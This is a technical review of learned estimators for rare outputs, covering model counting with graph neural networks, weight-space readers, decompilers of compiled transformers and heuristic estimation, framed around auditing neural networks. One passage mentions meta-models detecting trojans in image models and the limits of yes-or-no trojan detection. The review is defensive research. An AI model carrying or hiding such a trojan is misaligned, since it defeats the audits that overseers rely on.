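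Kuck and colleagues ran an exact counting program, DSharp, on 1,896 benchmark formulas for up to 5,000 seconds each, and it finished 928. After dropping some formulas for other reasons, they trained a separate BPNN for each of seven categories, using 9 to 73 formulas per category. To test transfer to harder problems, they trained on the 70% of formulas that DSharp had solved fastest and tested on the slowest 30%. The table compares this with a random split for four categories, again by root mean squared error in the natural logarithm.

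| Formulas | Random split | Trained on easy, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, or_50 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Medical diagnosis, or_100 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Grid networks, "90" | 2.18 | 2.86 |
| Translated bit-level problems | 4.24 | 10.10 |

The loss of accuracy is negligible for or_100, but for the translated problems the typical error grew from a factor of about 70 to a factor of about 24,000. "Hard" here means slow for DSharp, not necessarily large. DSharp could finish even the hardest test formulas, so these results don't show how the BPNNs would do on the 968 formulas it could not finish.

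In belief propagation, the message to a neighbour leaves out the information that came from that neighbour. When Kuck and colleagues dropped this rule from the BPNN, its error on the translated problems was 6.6 with a random split but 949 on the hard formulas. On or_100, the two errors were 2.4 and 289. On the grid formulas, however, dropping the rule improved the results. Hand-derived formulas greatly reduced the training data that Pepper's estimator needed. In the BPNN, they also seem to have improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

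*Learning to Reason* (Abboud, Ceylan and Lukasiewicz, 2019) estimates the probability that a different kind of formula is true. An example is (A and B) or (C and not D), which is true if at least one bracket is true. Each variable is true with its own probability. The labels come from the KLM algorithm (after Karp, Luby and Madras), which has at least a 95% chance of coming within 10% of the true probability. Like NPAQ's counts, these labels are approximate but have the same relative accuracy for rare and common events.

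KLM achieves this by drawing only inputs for which the event occurs. It picks a bracket at random, choosing more probable brackets more often, sets that bracket's variables to make it true, and draws the remaining variables as usual. Adding up the brackets' probabilities would count an input several times if it makes several brackets true, so the algorithm estimates the overlap by checking each drawn input against other randomly chosen brackets. A formula with 750 brackets takes about 2.4 million trials, whether its probability is one half or one in a billion. The method works because making any one bracket true makes the whole formula true. In the formulas whose solutions Kuck and colleagues counted, all the brackets have to be true at once, and no comparable algorithm is available.

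Because these labels took little compute to produce, Abboud and colleagues could train a GNN on about 100,000 formulas with 50 to 5,000 variables. They measured how often the GNN's estimate was within a fixed distance of KLM's.

| Test formulas | Within 0.02 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 5,000 variables | 87.4% | 98.8% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 variables | 79.9% | 89.9% | 97.1% |
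| 15,000 variables | 72.4% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| 10,000 or 15,000 variables, 13 per bracket | 40.0% | 56.3% | 82.5% |

Most of the error was in the last row, where each bracket has 13 conditions. If the variables are fair, such a bracket is true once in 8,192 cases. The largest training formulas had 3,750 brackets, so at this length an average of less than 0.5 brackets would be true. The largest test formulas had 11,250, for an average of about 1.4. A formula's probability is most sensitive to its details when this average is near one. The GNN's training set included formulas with averages near one, but only with shorter brackets.

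The number of message rounds also affected transfer. The GNN normally ran for eight rounds. A version with 32 rounds was almost as accurate on formulas of familiar sizes, but on formulas with 15,000 variables, 87.9% of its estimates were within 0.1 of the label, compared with 94.8% for the eight-round version. Comparing the versions only on familiar sizes would have missed nearly all of this difference.

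### When neighbourhoods look alike

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) explains why graph size matters only in some cases. Its central idea is the d-pattern, which describes the information a GNN can extract about a node in d rounds. If all nodes start with the same label, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours. Its 2-pattern adds how many neighbours each of those neighbours has, and so on.

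A GNN with d rounds always gives the same output for nodes with the same d-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a slightly deeper GNN can give any chosen output for each pattern. Training on small graphs therefore does not determine the outputs for patterns that occur only in large ones. For example, a GNN can count a graph's links by adding up every node's number of neighbours and halving the total, which works for graphs of any size. Another GNN could handle nodes with up to 20 neighbours correctly but give arbitrary outputs for nodes with more. If no training node has more than 20 neighbours, both GNNs have zero training error.

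This proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Yehudai and colleagues tested this by labelling random graphs with the outputs of a GNN that had random weights, which guaranteed that a perfect solution for all sizes existed. They trained new GNNs on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, linking each pair of nodes with probability 0.3, so a node had about 13 neighbours on average. When they kept this probability for larger graphs, nodes had more neighbours (about 45 in a graph of 150 nodes), and the error grew steadily with size. When they lowered the probability to keep the number of neighbours constant, the GNNs did much better on large graphs. In another test on graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at a link probability of 0.15, which gives about 15 neighbours.

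This fits the earlier results quite well. In a grid, a variable away from the edge has four neighbours whether the grid is 10 by 10 or 14 by 14, and the BPNN kept its advantage over belief propagation. In the community problems, every node interacts with every other, so going from 15 nodes to 20 gives each node 19 neighbours instead of 14, and the error rose sharply. The formulas used by Abboud and colleagues are a mixed case, because the number of brackets grew in proportion to the number of variables, so a typical variable appeared in about as many brackets as before, but their GNN also has one node for the whole formula. That node receives a message from every bracket, and in the largest formulas it received three times as many messages as in training.

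The proofs assume that links have no strengths, but the factors of a graphical model do, so those strengths would have to be similar too. Strength also determines how far a variable's influence extends. In a long chain of variables with the factors 3 and 1 from the triangle, each link halves the influence of the first variable, leaving 0.1% after ten links. With factors of 199 and 1, each link passes on 99%, leaving about 90% after ten links. A GNN with ten rounds cannot use information from further away than ten links. It could therefore be accurate on weakly coupled chains of any length and still fail on strongly coupled ones, even though every neighbourhood in a long chain also occurs in a shorter one.

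In experiments by Yehudai and colleagues on artificial tasks, adding even one labelled example from the larger graphs improved accuracy significantly. This suggests labelling a few problems near the target size as well as small ones, even if each large problem takes far more computation.

### Newer estimators and mixed labels

Later work has mainly tried to handle loops better. *Graph Neural Networks for Propositional Model Counting* (2022) built on the BPNN. *Attn-JGNN* (Zhang and Lai, 2025) groups nearby variables and clauses into clusters and passes messages within and between them. Larger clusters can account for more loops but need more computation. Zhang and Lai report accuracy gains, measured by root mean squared error, of 31% and 45% over two earlier learned counters, NSNet and BPGAT.

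Their main dataset has 46,200 formulas, far more than the few dozen per category in 2020, and each has 100 to 600 variables. It has the same selection problem, because DSharp again supplied the exact labels and Zhang and Lai discarded every formula it could not finish in 5,000 seconds. They also split this dataset into training and test sets without separating small formulas from large ones, so the gains on it are for new formulas of kinds already seen in training.

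*In-Context Graphical Inference* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) imitates variable elimination, an exact method that sums out one variable at a time. In the triangle, summing out C leaves a new factor between A and B, equal to 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 if they agree and 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 if they differ. Multiplying this by the factor A and B already had gives 30 and 6, and summing over A and B again gives 108. When there are many variables, a new factor can involve so many of them that its table is too large to store. Cheng and colleagues train a transformer to predict a compressed version of each table.

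The training labels are exact for models whose tables stay small enough and sampled for the rest. Several sampling runs for each model show how uncertain its labels are. The training loss gives less weight to uncertain labels and penalises the network for being more confident than the samples justify. This is more complicated than discarding the uncertain cases, but it keeps the models that are hardest to sample. A training set for rare outputs could mix exact and sampled labels in the same way.

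Cheng and colleagues report an average error in the marginals of 0.020 on a standard set of benchmarks, compared with 0.041 for the best earlier method. They also tested their method on models from physics with 500 variables and conflicting interactions, where no setting satisfies every factor. Its average error was 0.048, compared with 0.105 for a BPNN, and belief propagation did not converge. One of these models couples every pair of variables, so the first table in an exact elimination would have 2^499 entries, and the reference answers for that model must therefore be estimates.

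### Small probabilities

Most of these results concern marginals or counts that are not especially rare, and mistakes on the rare ones would barely change error measures such as squared error. For example, estimating a probability of 10^-9 as 10^-6 adds only about 10^-6 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence used by Yoon and colleagues.

The formulas with long brackets in the work by Abboud and colleagues have tail probabilities. With fair variables, a formula with 11,250 brackets of 34 conditions each is true with probability below 10^-6. The GNN scored 100% on large formulas with 21 or 34 conditions per bracket, even at the tightest threshold, but an estimator that always returned zero would have done about as well. The training was better suited to rare events than the scoring, because the GNN learned to predict the logarithm of the probability. KLM's labels are accurate in relative terms,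 so someone could retrain this GNN and measure its errors on a logarithmic scale.

Kuck and colleagues looked at very small marginals. In the community problems, a node almost certainly belongs to one community, so the probability that it belongs to the other is tiny. Belief propagation's estimate of this probability was sometimes off by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. On 15-node graphs, the BPNN's estimates were on average almost five orders of magnitude closer to the truth than belief propagation's, but only about one order closer than the standard GNN's.

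The BPNN learned to predict ln Z for each problem separately, but a marginal depends on the difference between two such predictions. If both have an error of 4.2 and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 5.9, which puts the marginal off by a factor of about 350. Errors that the two predictions share cancel out, but the BPNN wasn't trained to make its errors cancel. Kuck and colleagues suggest training on the difference directly. For a rare event, that would mean using the log-probability as the label, as the recipe does.

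## Models trained to read the weights of other networks

The estimators for graphical models and formulas receive the whole problem as a graph. A model can similarly take another neural network's weights as input and predict something about that network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats this as a research field, with collections of trained networks, called model zoos, as its data. Most such models predict a network's accuracy or the settings used to train it, and none seems to have been trained to predict tail probabilities. Their results still provide evidence of how well these models work on networks that are larger than their training examples or built differently.

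### Reordering neurons

The simplest input is a list of all the weights. The trouble is that many different lists describe the same function. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the output

4 ReLU(x1 − 2x2) + 5 ReLU(3x2).

For example, a network might have two hidden units with incoming weights (1, −2) and (0, 3) and outgoing weights 4 and 5. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from 1, −2, 0, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 3, 1, −2, 5, 4. The swap doesn't change the network's output on any input, so it doesn't change any output probability. But a weight reader with a separate coefficient for each position in the list will generally give different answers for the two lists.

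Let W and b be a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases, V its outgoing weights, and P a matrix that reorders its neurons. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. ARC's 432-parameter network in AlgZoo has 16 hidden neurons, which can be ordered in 16! ways, so about 2 × 10^13 lists of weights describe the same network.

Reordered copies of a network share the original's exact label, so they can serve as extra training examples without any new labels being computed, but no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Most recent weight readers are therefore designed so that reordering cannot affect the answer. Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues (2023), in *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying*, compromise by adding a training penalty that grows when reordered copies of a network get different encodings.

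Transformers allow further reorderings. An attention head compares two sets of numbers, queries and keys, using only their dot products, so reordering both in the same way doesn't change the head's output. Reordering whole heads within a layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

### Statistics, graphs and sequences

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) summarises each layer by the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of its weights, and does the same for its biases. A four-layer network gives 56 numbers. They don't depend on the order of the neurons and can be computed for layers of any width. But a network with more layers produces a longer list, which the same predictor cannot accept. The statistics also discard all information about which neurons are connected to which.

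A graph representation keeps the connections between neurons by making each neuron a node and each weight a number attached to a link. A GNN can process such graphs at many sizes, and its output does not depend on the order of the neurons. However, Andreis and colleagues found that one such model needs the largest filter size to be specified before training, and that it could not process transformers after being trained on convolutional networks.

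Graphs of large networks also take a lot of computation to process. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026), a transformer with 85 million parameters has about 84,000 neuron nodes, so letting every node exchange information with every other would involve about seven billion pairs. Kozyra and Bronstein instead group the neurons that must be reordered in the same way, which leaves 301 groups and about 90,000 pairs. Their weight-reading model still processes individual weights, but only the groups exchange information across the whole network.

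An earlier graph representation of transformers mistakenly leaves out which attention head a weight belongs to. Two transformers that compute different functions can then have the same graph, so a model that reads the graph has to give both the same estimate even if their tail probabilities differ.

A third approach is to split the weights into pieces and process them as a sequence, as a language model processes words. Andreis and colleagues split each layer into chunks of equal size, encode each chunk, combine these encodings into a description of the layer, and combine the layer descriptions into a description of the network.

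| What the reader takes in | Can reordering neurons change the answer? | Does it accept new sizes and architectures? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all weights | Yes | No |
| Statistics of each layer | No | New widths, but not a new number of layers |
| A graph of neurons | No | Yes, if it has the same types of connection |
| A sequence of chunks | Yes, though training can discourage it | Yes |

Accepting a larger network is no guarantee of reading it accurately, as the GNNs trained on small graphs showed.

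### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues trained 120,000 small convolutional networks, 30,000 on each of four image datasets, with randomly chosen training settings. Each network had 4,970 parameters. For each dataset, they fitted decision trees to 15,000 networks to predict accuracy on test images, then tested the trees on the rest. Trees given 56 summary statistics of the weights explained 98.4% to 99.3% of the variation in accuracy. Trees given the full list of weights did slightly worse, at 97.0% to 98.9%, probably because the list is much longer and the trees cannot easily compute statistics from it.

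The task was easier than these scores suggest. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. Among the networks trained with two common optimisers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the largest bias in the final layer perfectly separated the failed networks from the successful ones. The training settings, without any weights, explained 92% to 94% of the variation.

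*Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) introduced 27 zoos containing 50,360 networks, each with between about 2,500 and 11 million parameters. Its results show how much the order of the neurons can matter. On eight zoos with varied training settings and a new random starting point for nearly every network, a linear model using the full list of weights scored an R² between −0.80 and 0.50. R² is the share of variation explained, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. When the networks shared ten random seeds, the scores rose to between 0.62 and 0.84. Networks that start from the same weights probably keep similar neurons in the same positions, so their weight lists would be comparable. Layer statistics gave scores between 0.69 and 0.91 in both cases.

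A test can also be too easy if its networks differ from those in the training set only in their random seed. Unterthiner and colleagues examined another group's collection and found that networks differing only in their seed had nearly the same gap between training and test accuracy. A predictor can then do well by recognising the settings each network was trained with. The same could happen with rare outputs if the test networks are near-copies of networks whose probabilities were used to train the estimator.

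### Networks from another zoo

Researchers usually measure transfer with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of networks that the predictor ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A score of 0.6 means about 80% of pairs are in the right order, and random guessing scores about zero.

Unterthiner and colleagues tested their predictors on networks trained on the other three datasets, and on 216 much larger networks called ResNets. The ResNets had a different number of layers, so the predictor could use only the 14 statistics of the last layer. Another group had trained the ResNets, so the training procedure also differed.

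Andreis and colleagues trained their reader on convolutional networks of one design and tested it on another design, and then on transformers about five times as large. They also quote results for HyperRep, a reader from Schürholt's group that takes the full list of weights as input. Kozyra and Bronstein trained theirs on 516 vision transformers with up to 2.1 million parameters and tested it on new designs, including some with 2.8 to 9.1 million.

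| Reader | Test networks | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Unterthiner and colleagues | Same dataset as in training | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| | Other datasets | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| | ResNets | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| HyperRep | Same dataset as in training | 0.45 |
| | Two other datasets | 0.10 and 0.15 |
| Andreis and colleagues | Convolutional networks of a new design | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| | Transformers | 0.33 to 0.46 |
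| Kozyra and Bronstein | New transformer designs, similar size | 0.80 |
| | New transformer designs, larger | 0.75 |

The rows come from different experiments, so the drop in each weight-reading model's scores matters more than the differences between models. Changing the dataset or the design lowered the scores considerably, except in the last experiment.

Andreis and colleagues tested a simple baseline that treated all the weights as an unordered set. It scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the new convolutional design, slightly better on average than a reader that used the graph of connections. It scored only about 0.2 on transformers, but for convolutional networks a rough summary of the weights was apparently enough to rank them by accuracy moderately well.

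Ranking networks by accuracy is also easier than predicting the accuracy itself. Most of the networks trained on handwritten digits had an accuracy above 60%, while the best ones trained on CIFAR10 reached about 55%. A predictor trained on one group can therefore rank the other reasonably well and still get nearly every accuracy wrong. Ranking would not be enough for a safety audit, which has to estimate the probability of a rare output.

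### The 2026 transformer zoo

Kozyra and Bronstein's result is the strongest evidence so far that a weight reader can transfer to larger networks. Their model zoo contains 1,200 transformers, made by training each of 100 designs in 12 ways. For each network, the reader predicts 60 average losses, one for each of the clean, blurred and noisy versions of 20 groups of images. These losses give more detail than a single accuracy figure, but each is still an average over common inputs.

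On the larger networks, Kozyra and Bronstein's reader had a tau of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the best competing reader. The results are less favourable when measured by squared error. Compared with always predicting the training average, their reader reduced the error by 77% on networks of familiar size and by 67% on larger ones, while the best competitors reduced it by 55% and 33%. Letting the groups of neurons exchange information across the whole network seems to be important, because tau on the larger networks fell from 0.72 to 0.44 when Kozyra and Bronstein removed this exchange from a smaller version of the reader.

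Each tau compares only networks of the same design, and every design was trained in the same 12 ways, combining four amounts of training data with three learning rates. A reader that learned to recognise the training settings from the weights could therefore rank the networks fairly well, even if it extracted little information about how they process images. The experiment tests transfer to new designs but not to new training procedures, and Kozyra and Bronstein say that transfer to other families of models and other tasks remains untested. They trained each version of their reader only once.

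The reader can process much larger networks, including a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on a single graphics card. That experiment used random weights and made-up labels, so it measured memory use, not accuracy. The software does not support recurrent networks, which rules out ARC's second-largest-number networks. It also does not support rotary embeddings, a method of encoding positions that many current language models use.

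A broader training set might help with unfamiliar networks. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) reports that a reader trained on varied public models from Hugging Face often did better than readers trained on laboratory zoos, and that it generalised to models for kinds of data it had not seen. Nobody could calculate exact tail probabilities for all these models, but a reader could first learn general features from them without labels, and then train on small networks with exact labels to estimate probabilities.

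### Turning weights back into programs

Some weight readers are trained to recover the algorithm that a network runs. The recovered algorithm would be very useful for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs, because a program's output probabilities are sometimes easy to calculate. Compilers such as Tracr can generate any number of training pairs, each a program and the weights that implement it.

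Langosco and colleagues trained models of this kind, which they call meta-models. According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they used meta-models to recover programs from compiled transformers and to detect trojans in image models. Trojans normally get into image models through training on altered pictures, so the second task is closer to reading ordinary networks. But trojan detection gives a yes-or-no answer, and an auditor cannot learn from it how often inputs from a given distribution will trigger the trojan.

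In *Inverse Tracr*, a related thesis supervised by Langosco, Baker (2023) trained a meta-model that predicted up to 73% of the symbols in a program correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, the model would recover an entire 20-symbol program only about once in 500 attempts.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, by Thurnherr and Riesen, describes a more successful decompiler. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them into transformers. Their decompiler reads each weight matrix as one item in a sequence and writes the program one symbol at a time, using a design borrowed from speech recognition. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

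Many of the test programs probably computed the same functions as programs in the decompiler's training data. In a sample of 10,000 programs from that data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the data on all 1,000 inputs that Thurnherr and Riesen tried. As with the InterpBench models, agreement on a limited number of inputs provides little information about rare outputs.

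One wrong symbol can greatly change a tail probability. In the network that detects runs of ones, misreading the constant by 1 would roughly double or halve the probability. A wrong comparison or a missing condition could change it by many orders of magnitude.

It is unclear whether these decompilers would work on ordinarily trained networks, whose weights are not mostly zero. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it reads. At that ratio, a decompiler for a network with a billion parameters would need a trillion. Lindner and colleagues, who created Tracr, advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not proof that a method works.

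To move towards more realistic networks, Baker made one set of training examples by compressing compiled transformers. For another set, Baker trained new networks from scratch, with each block learning to match the corresponding block of a compiled transformer. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary transformers, but ordinary training does not specify what each block should compute.

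*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* describes a method that rewrites each network as a program and then simplifies the program. The method does not use a meta-model trained on thousands of examples, and it worked on some small, ordinarily trained transformers.

### Why accuracy is the easier target

A small change in a network's weights usually has little effect on its accuracy, which depends on common inputs, but it can greatly change the probability of a rare output. Suppose a language model outputs a particular token when that token's score exceeds all the others, and the gap between its score and the highest other score is Gaussian. If the average gap is six standard deviations below zero, the model outputs the token with probability 9.9 × 10^-10. Raising the token's bias by half a standard deviation increases this to 1.9 × 10^-8, about 19 times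 as high. Yet the model's answer changes on fewer than two inputs in 100 million, so its accuracy can change by no more than that.

Such a difference is too small to detect from accuracy labels. With 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. The predictor adds its own error. Even when it explains 99% of the variance in accuracy, its typical error is a tenth of the standard deviation among the networks. If that standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the typical error is two points, which is acceptable for predicting accuracy but millions of times larger than the change in the example.

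Training the same reader on log-probabilities would remove the problem with the labels, but the reader would also need different information. Layer statistics predict accuracy very well even though they ignore the connections between neurons, but they could not distinguish the two-unit ReLU networks from earlier. In the first network, the units take different inputs, and the incoming weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1. In the second, both units take the first input, and the weights are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The layer statistics are identical, but the second network's output exceeds 5 about 30 times as often.

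Predicting accuracy is also easier because networks differ in how well they were trained, and these differences affect weights throughout the network. Pepper's random networks lack such differences, and all their layers have nearly the same weight statistics. His attempt to predict their average activations directly from the weights did poorly. Networks with the same accuracy but different rare behaviour could be similarly hard to tell apart.

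One could test this with existing tools. Brute force can label 100,000 small networks with 20 binary inputs in about five hours, and Kozyra and Bronstein's reader already accepts networks of this type. One could train the reader on the logarithms of the probabilities and compare it with a simple predictor trained on the same targets but given only layer statistics. The difference in their accuracy would show how much information about the connections improves the estimates. The test set should include pairs of networks with the same statistics and accuracy but very different tail probabilities, so that neither predictor could succeed just by estimating how well a network was trained.

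## When an estimator can carry over to networks that work differently

How well an estimator transfers depends on how its training networks differ from the networks people want to use it on, and a short formula makes this relationship precise.

### Reweighting the training error

Let ℓ(N) be the estimator's loss on a network N. Let r(N) be the share of N in the training family, and t(N) its share among the target networks, where people want to use the estimator. The average loss on the target networks is

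Σ t(N) ℓ(N) = Σ r(N) × (t(N)/r(N)) × ℓ(N).

The right-hand side is the average loss on the training family, with each network weighted by its probability among the targets divided by its probability in training. Importance sampling uses the same kind of ratio to correct for a changed input distribution. The formula works only if every target network could also occur in training, because otherwise it divides by zero.

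The table groups networks by mechanism, with made-up shares and losses. The loss is the squared error of the natural logarithm.

| Mechanism | Share in training | Share among targets | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small contributions add up | 90% | 20% | 0.5 |
| A counter reaches its limit | 10% | 30% | 2 |
| Three conditions hold at once | 0% | 50% | Unknown |

The training error is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65, whatever the estimator's loss on the three-condition networks. If the estimator does as well on those networks as on the counters, its average loss on the targets is 1.7. If its estimates for them are typically off by 20 natural-log units, a factor of about 500 million, the average is 200.7. Testing on more networks from the training family could not distinguish these two cases.

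A mechanism that is rare but not absent in training causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose one training network in 10,000 has it, but half of the targets do. A set of 100,000 training networks then contains about ten examples. If losses vary about as much among networks with the mechanism as among those without it, the set measures the target error only as precisely as 40 networks drawn from the targets would. Fitting is also harder, because a loss of 100 on networks with the mechanism adds only 0.01 to the training error but 50 to the target error.

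A designer who knew the target shares could generate more of the underrepresented networks. But nobody knows these shares for a large language model, since knowing them would require a list of the mechanisms behind its rare outputs.

An estimator can still be correct for networks that rely on a mechanism absent from its training networks. For example, belief propagation with learned corrections can be exact on trees whatever its parameters. Evidence that an estimator carries over has to come from its design or from tests on other networks, because its training error provides none.

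### Why networks with exact labels are a biased sample

Because the training networks must have exactly known probabilities, they are likely to lack some mechanisms found in large trained networks. When a computer can calculate a tail probability exactly, it is often because the network's parts are independent, few or simple, and the parts of a large trained network may be none of these.

In ARC's example, three independent conditions each have probability 10^-6. Roughly three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives 10^-18 as the probability that all three hold. Now suppose the conditions all depend on a hidden property of the input that occurs once in 100,000 cases. When it occurs, each condition holds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and otherwise none of them holds. Each condition still has probability 10^-6,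 but all three hold together with probability 10^-5 × 0.1^3 = 10^-8. Multiplying the separate probabilities still gives 10^-18, which is ten billion times too low.

If a training family contains only independent conditions, multiplying their probabilities is always right, so the labels would not favour a more general rule. Each way of labelling networks carries its own risk that the estimator will learn a rule too narrow for other networks.

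| Source of the label | What the network needs | What an estimator might wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | At most about 30 input bits | Each condition depends on a handful of inputs |
| Integrating over regions | Few continuous inputs | A few linear regions account for the event |
| Automaton | Few states | A small memory of the past is enough |
| Decision diagram | Coarse weights, local connections | Distant inputs do not interact |
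| Billions of samples | Small size, common enough events | No event is rarer than about 10^-9 |

Running every input is the least restrictive method, because it puts no limit on how the parts of a network interact. The units with shared bits were no harder to label than those with separate bits, so a training set can include common causes, as long as they fit into 20 or 30 bits.

Another remedy is to hide the convenient structure without changing the label. If a network reads fair bits, a designer can add layers in front that replace a bit x with the exclusive or (XOR) of x and another bit y, which is 1 when the two differ. Two ReLUs compute it:

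ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1).

The step is reversible because y stays available. It only rearranges the 2^n equally likely inputs, so every output keeps its probability. After many such steps, each condition depends on dozens of input bits, and an estimator can no longer succeed just by checking whether the conditions depend on separate bits. But the conditions are still independent. These networks are harder examples of the same mechanism, and an estimator does not learn about common causes from them.

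Training can also create dependences among neurons that don't show up in any pair. ARC does not expect its cumulant method to work on two-layer networks with arbitrary second-layer weights, because the largest cumulants may be high-order ones, which the method drops. Suppose three signals each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero. But all three signals equal 1 with probability 1/4, rather than the 1/8 that full independence would give. If a rare output requires 20 independent triples of this kind to be all ones, its probability is 2^-40, or about 9 × 10^-13. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would give 2^-60, which is about a million times too low.

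A network with 20 input bits can contain ten of these triples, so a designer who thinks of them can label them exactly. The greater danger is structures that training produces and no designer has thought of.

### Zero average error over a distribution

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tried to define what makes an estimator reasonable. Their starting principle is that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the information it has already used. One of their examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are calculated, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all 20 digits the estimate reaches the true sum, 78. The first guess of 90 would have been a bad one if somebody could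 have predicted the fall from the information used to make it.

To make the principle measurable, they define accuracy over a distribution of problems. Let Y be the true value and f the estimate. The basic condition is that the average error is zero:

E[Y − f] = 0.

A stronger condition requires E[(Y − f)X] = 0, where f is the estimate of Y and X is a quantity that might help to predict Y. This condition holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f could not reduce its mean squared error. Ordinary linear regression satisfies it for every variable the regression includes.

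Both conditions depend on the distribution. In another of their examples, Y = 2c1 + 3c2, where c1 and c2 are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3c2 ignores c1 but has zero average error, because c1 averages zero. On a new population where c1 averages 2, the same estimate is too low by 4 on average, while the full formula is still exact. A mechanism whose effects cancel out across the training family could cause the same failure in a learned estimator.

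Zero average error is also a weak requirement for rare events. If half of the networks produce the rare output with probability 10^-6 and half with probability 10^-12, an estimator that always gives 5 × 10^-7 has essentially zero average error, but its estimate is 500,000 times too high for the second half.

Christiano and colleagues found that even this limited kind of accuracy is hard to achieve when an estimator has to combine several partial calculations. Their main case is the average product of Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables, the answer is

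s12 s34 + s13 s24 + s14 s23,

where s12 is the covariance of variables 1 and 2, and so on. Each term pairs up the variables in a different way, and for 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms. A partial calculation adds up some of them, which can be quick even for a very large group if the group has a regular structure.

If the covariances are independent standard normal numbers, the three terms above, a, b and c, are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If one partial calculation gives a + b and another gives b + c, adding them counts b twice. Under this assumption, the best weighted sum takes two-thirds of each and has a mean squared error of 1/3, compared with 1 for either calculation alone. Finding this weight requires knowing how many terms the two calculations share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard in general, and they conjecture that no other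 fast method can combine such calculations accurately. Sampling can approximate the overlap, but it can require an enormous number of samples when the calculations are nearly identical.

They met a different obstacle with the permanent of a matrix, which is defined by the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. The permanent of a matrix with only positive entries is positive, but the estimator that satisfied their accuracy conditions sometimes gave a negative estimate for such a matrix. A natural alternative avoided this but was not accurate. They concluded that defining good estimators by their average error over a distribution was unlikely to succeed.

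These results do not rule out a learned estimator, which only has to be roughly right on the networks it receives. But they suggest that training it on more mechanisms may not be enough. It also has to combine them when a network uses several at once, so its training set needs networks with mixed mechanisms as well as networks with only one.

### Deductive and inductive estimates

Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes deductive estimates, which follow from an object's structure, from inductive ones, which generalise from observed cases. Suppose a logical circuit has ten input bits, and 100 of its 1,024 possible inputs have been tested and all gave the output 1. An inductive estimate of the average output is 1. A deductive estimator with no information about the circuit's structure would use those 100 outputs and give each of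 the other 924 an even chance of being 1, so its estimate would be (100 + 462)/1,024, or about 0.55. If the circuit had 100 input bits, the same number of tests would leave the deductive estimate almost exactly at 0.5.

Even if the inputs were picked by a fixed rule instead of at random, the first estimate would still assume that the unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones, so it would not be deductive.

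A learned estimator combines both kinds of reasoning. It calculates its answer from the structure of the network it is given, but its rules come from induction over other networks. That induction is weaker than the one behind ordinary sampling, where random inputs represent the input distribution because the tester draws them from it, whereas the training networks are not drawn from the population of large language models.

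Deduction can also go badly wrong when it leaves out dependences. Wu illustrates this with the number of valid Sudoku grids, which is about 7 × 10^21. There are (9!)^9 ways to fill the nine blocks so that each contains every digit once. In a grid filled this way, any particular row or column is valid with probability about 0.0028. Treating all 18 rows and columns as independent gives an estimate of 15,218 grids, more than 17 orders of magnitude too low.

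The same problem shows how a correction learned on a small case can fail on a larger one. A 4 by 4 Sudoku has 288 valid grids, but the same method estimates 0.2, which is 1,458 times too low. That error amounts to a factor of about 2.5 for each of the eight rows and columns. Applying the same factor to each of the 18 rows and columns of the full puzzle raises the estimate to about 2 × 10^11, which is still about 30 billion times too low, because the full puzzle needs a factor of 9.6. One size isn't enough to show how the factor grows, but exact counts at several sizes might be.

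One way to limit this risk is to learn as little of the estimator as possible. Wu's deduction-projection estimators alternate exact calculations with projections, which replace a complicated distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. Covariance propagation, for example, projects the distribution of each layer's activations onto a Gaussian. A learned estimator could keep the exact calculations and learn only the projections.

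### Objections to estimating low probabilities at all

David Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, doubts that ARC's work on low probability estimation will become useful. Several of his objections apply to learned estimators too.

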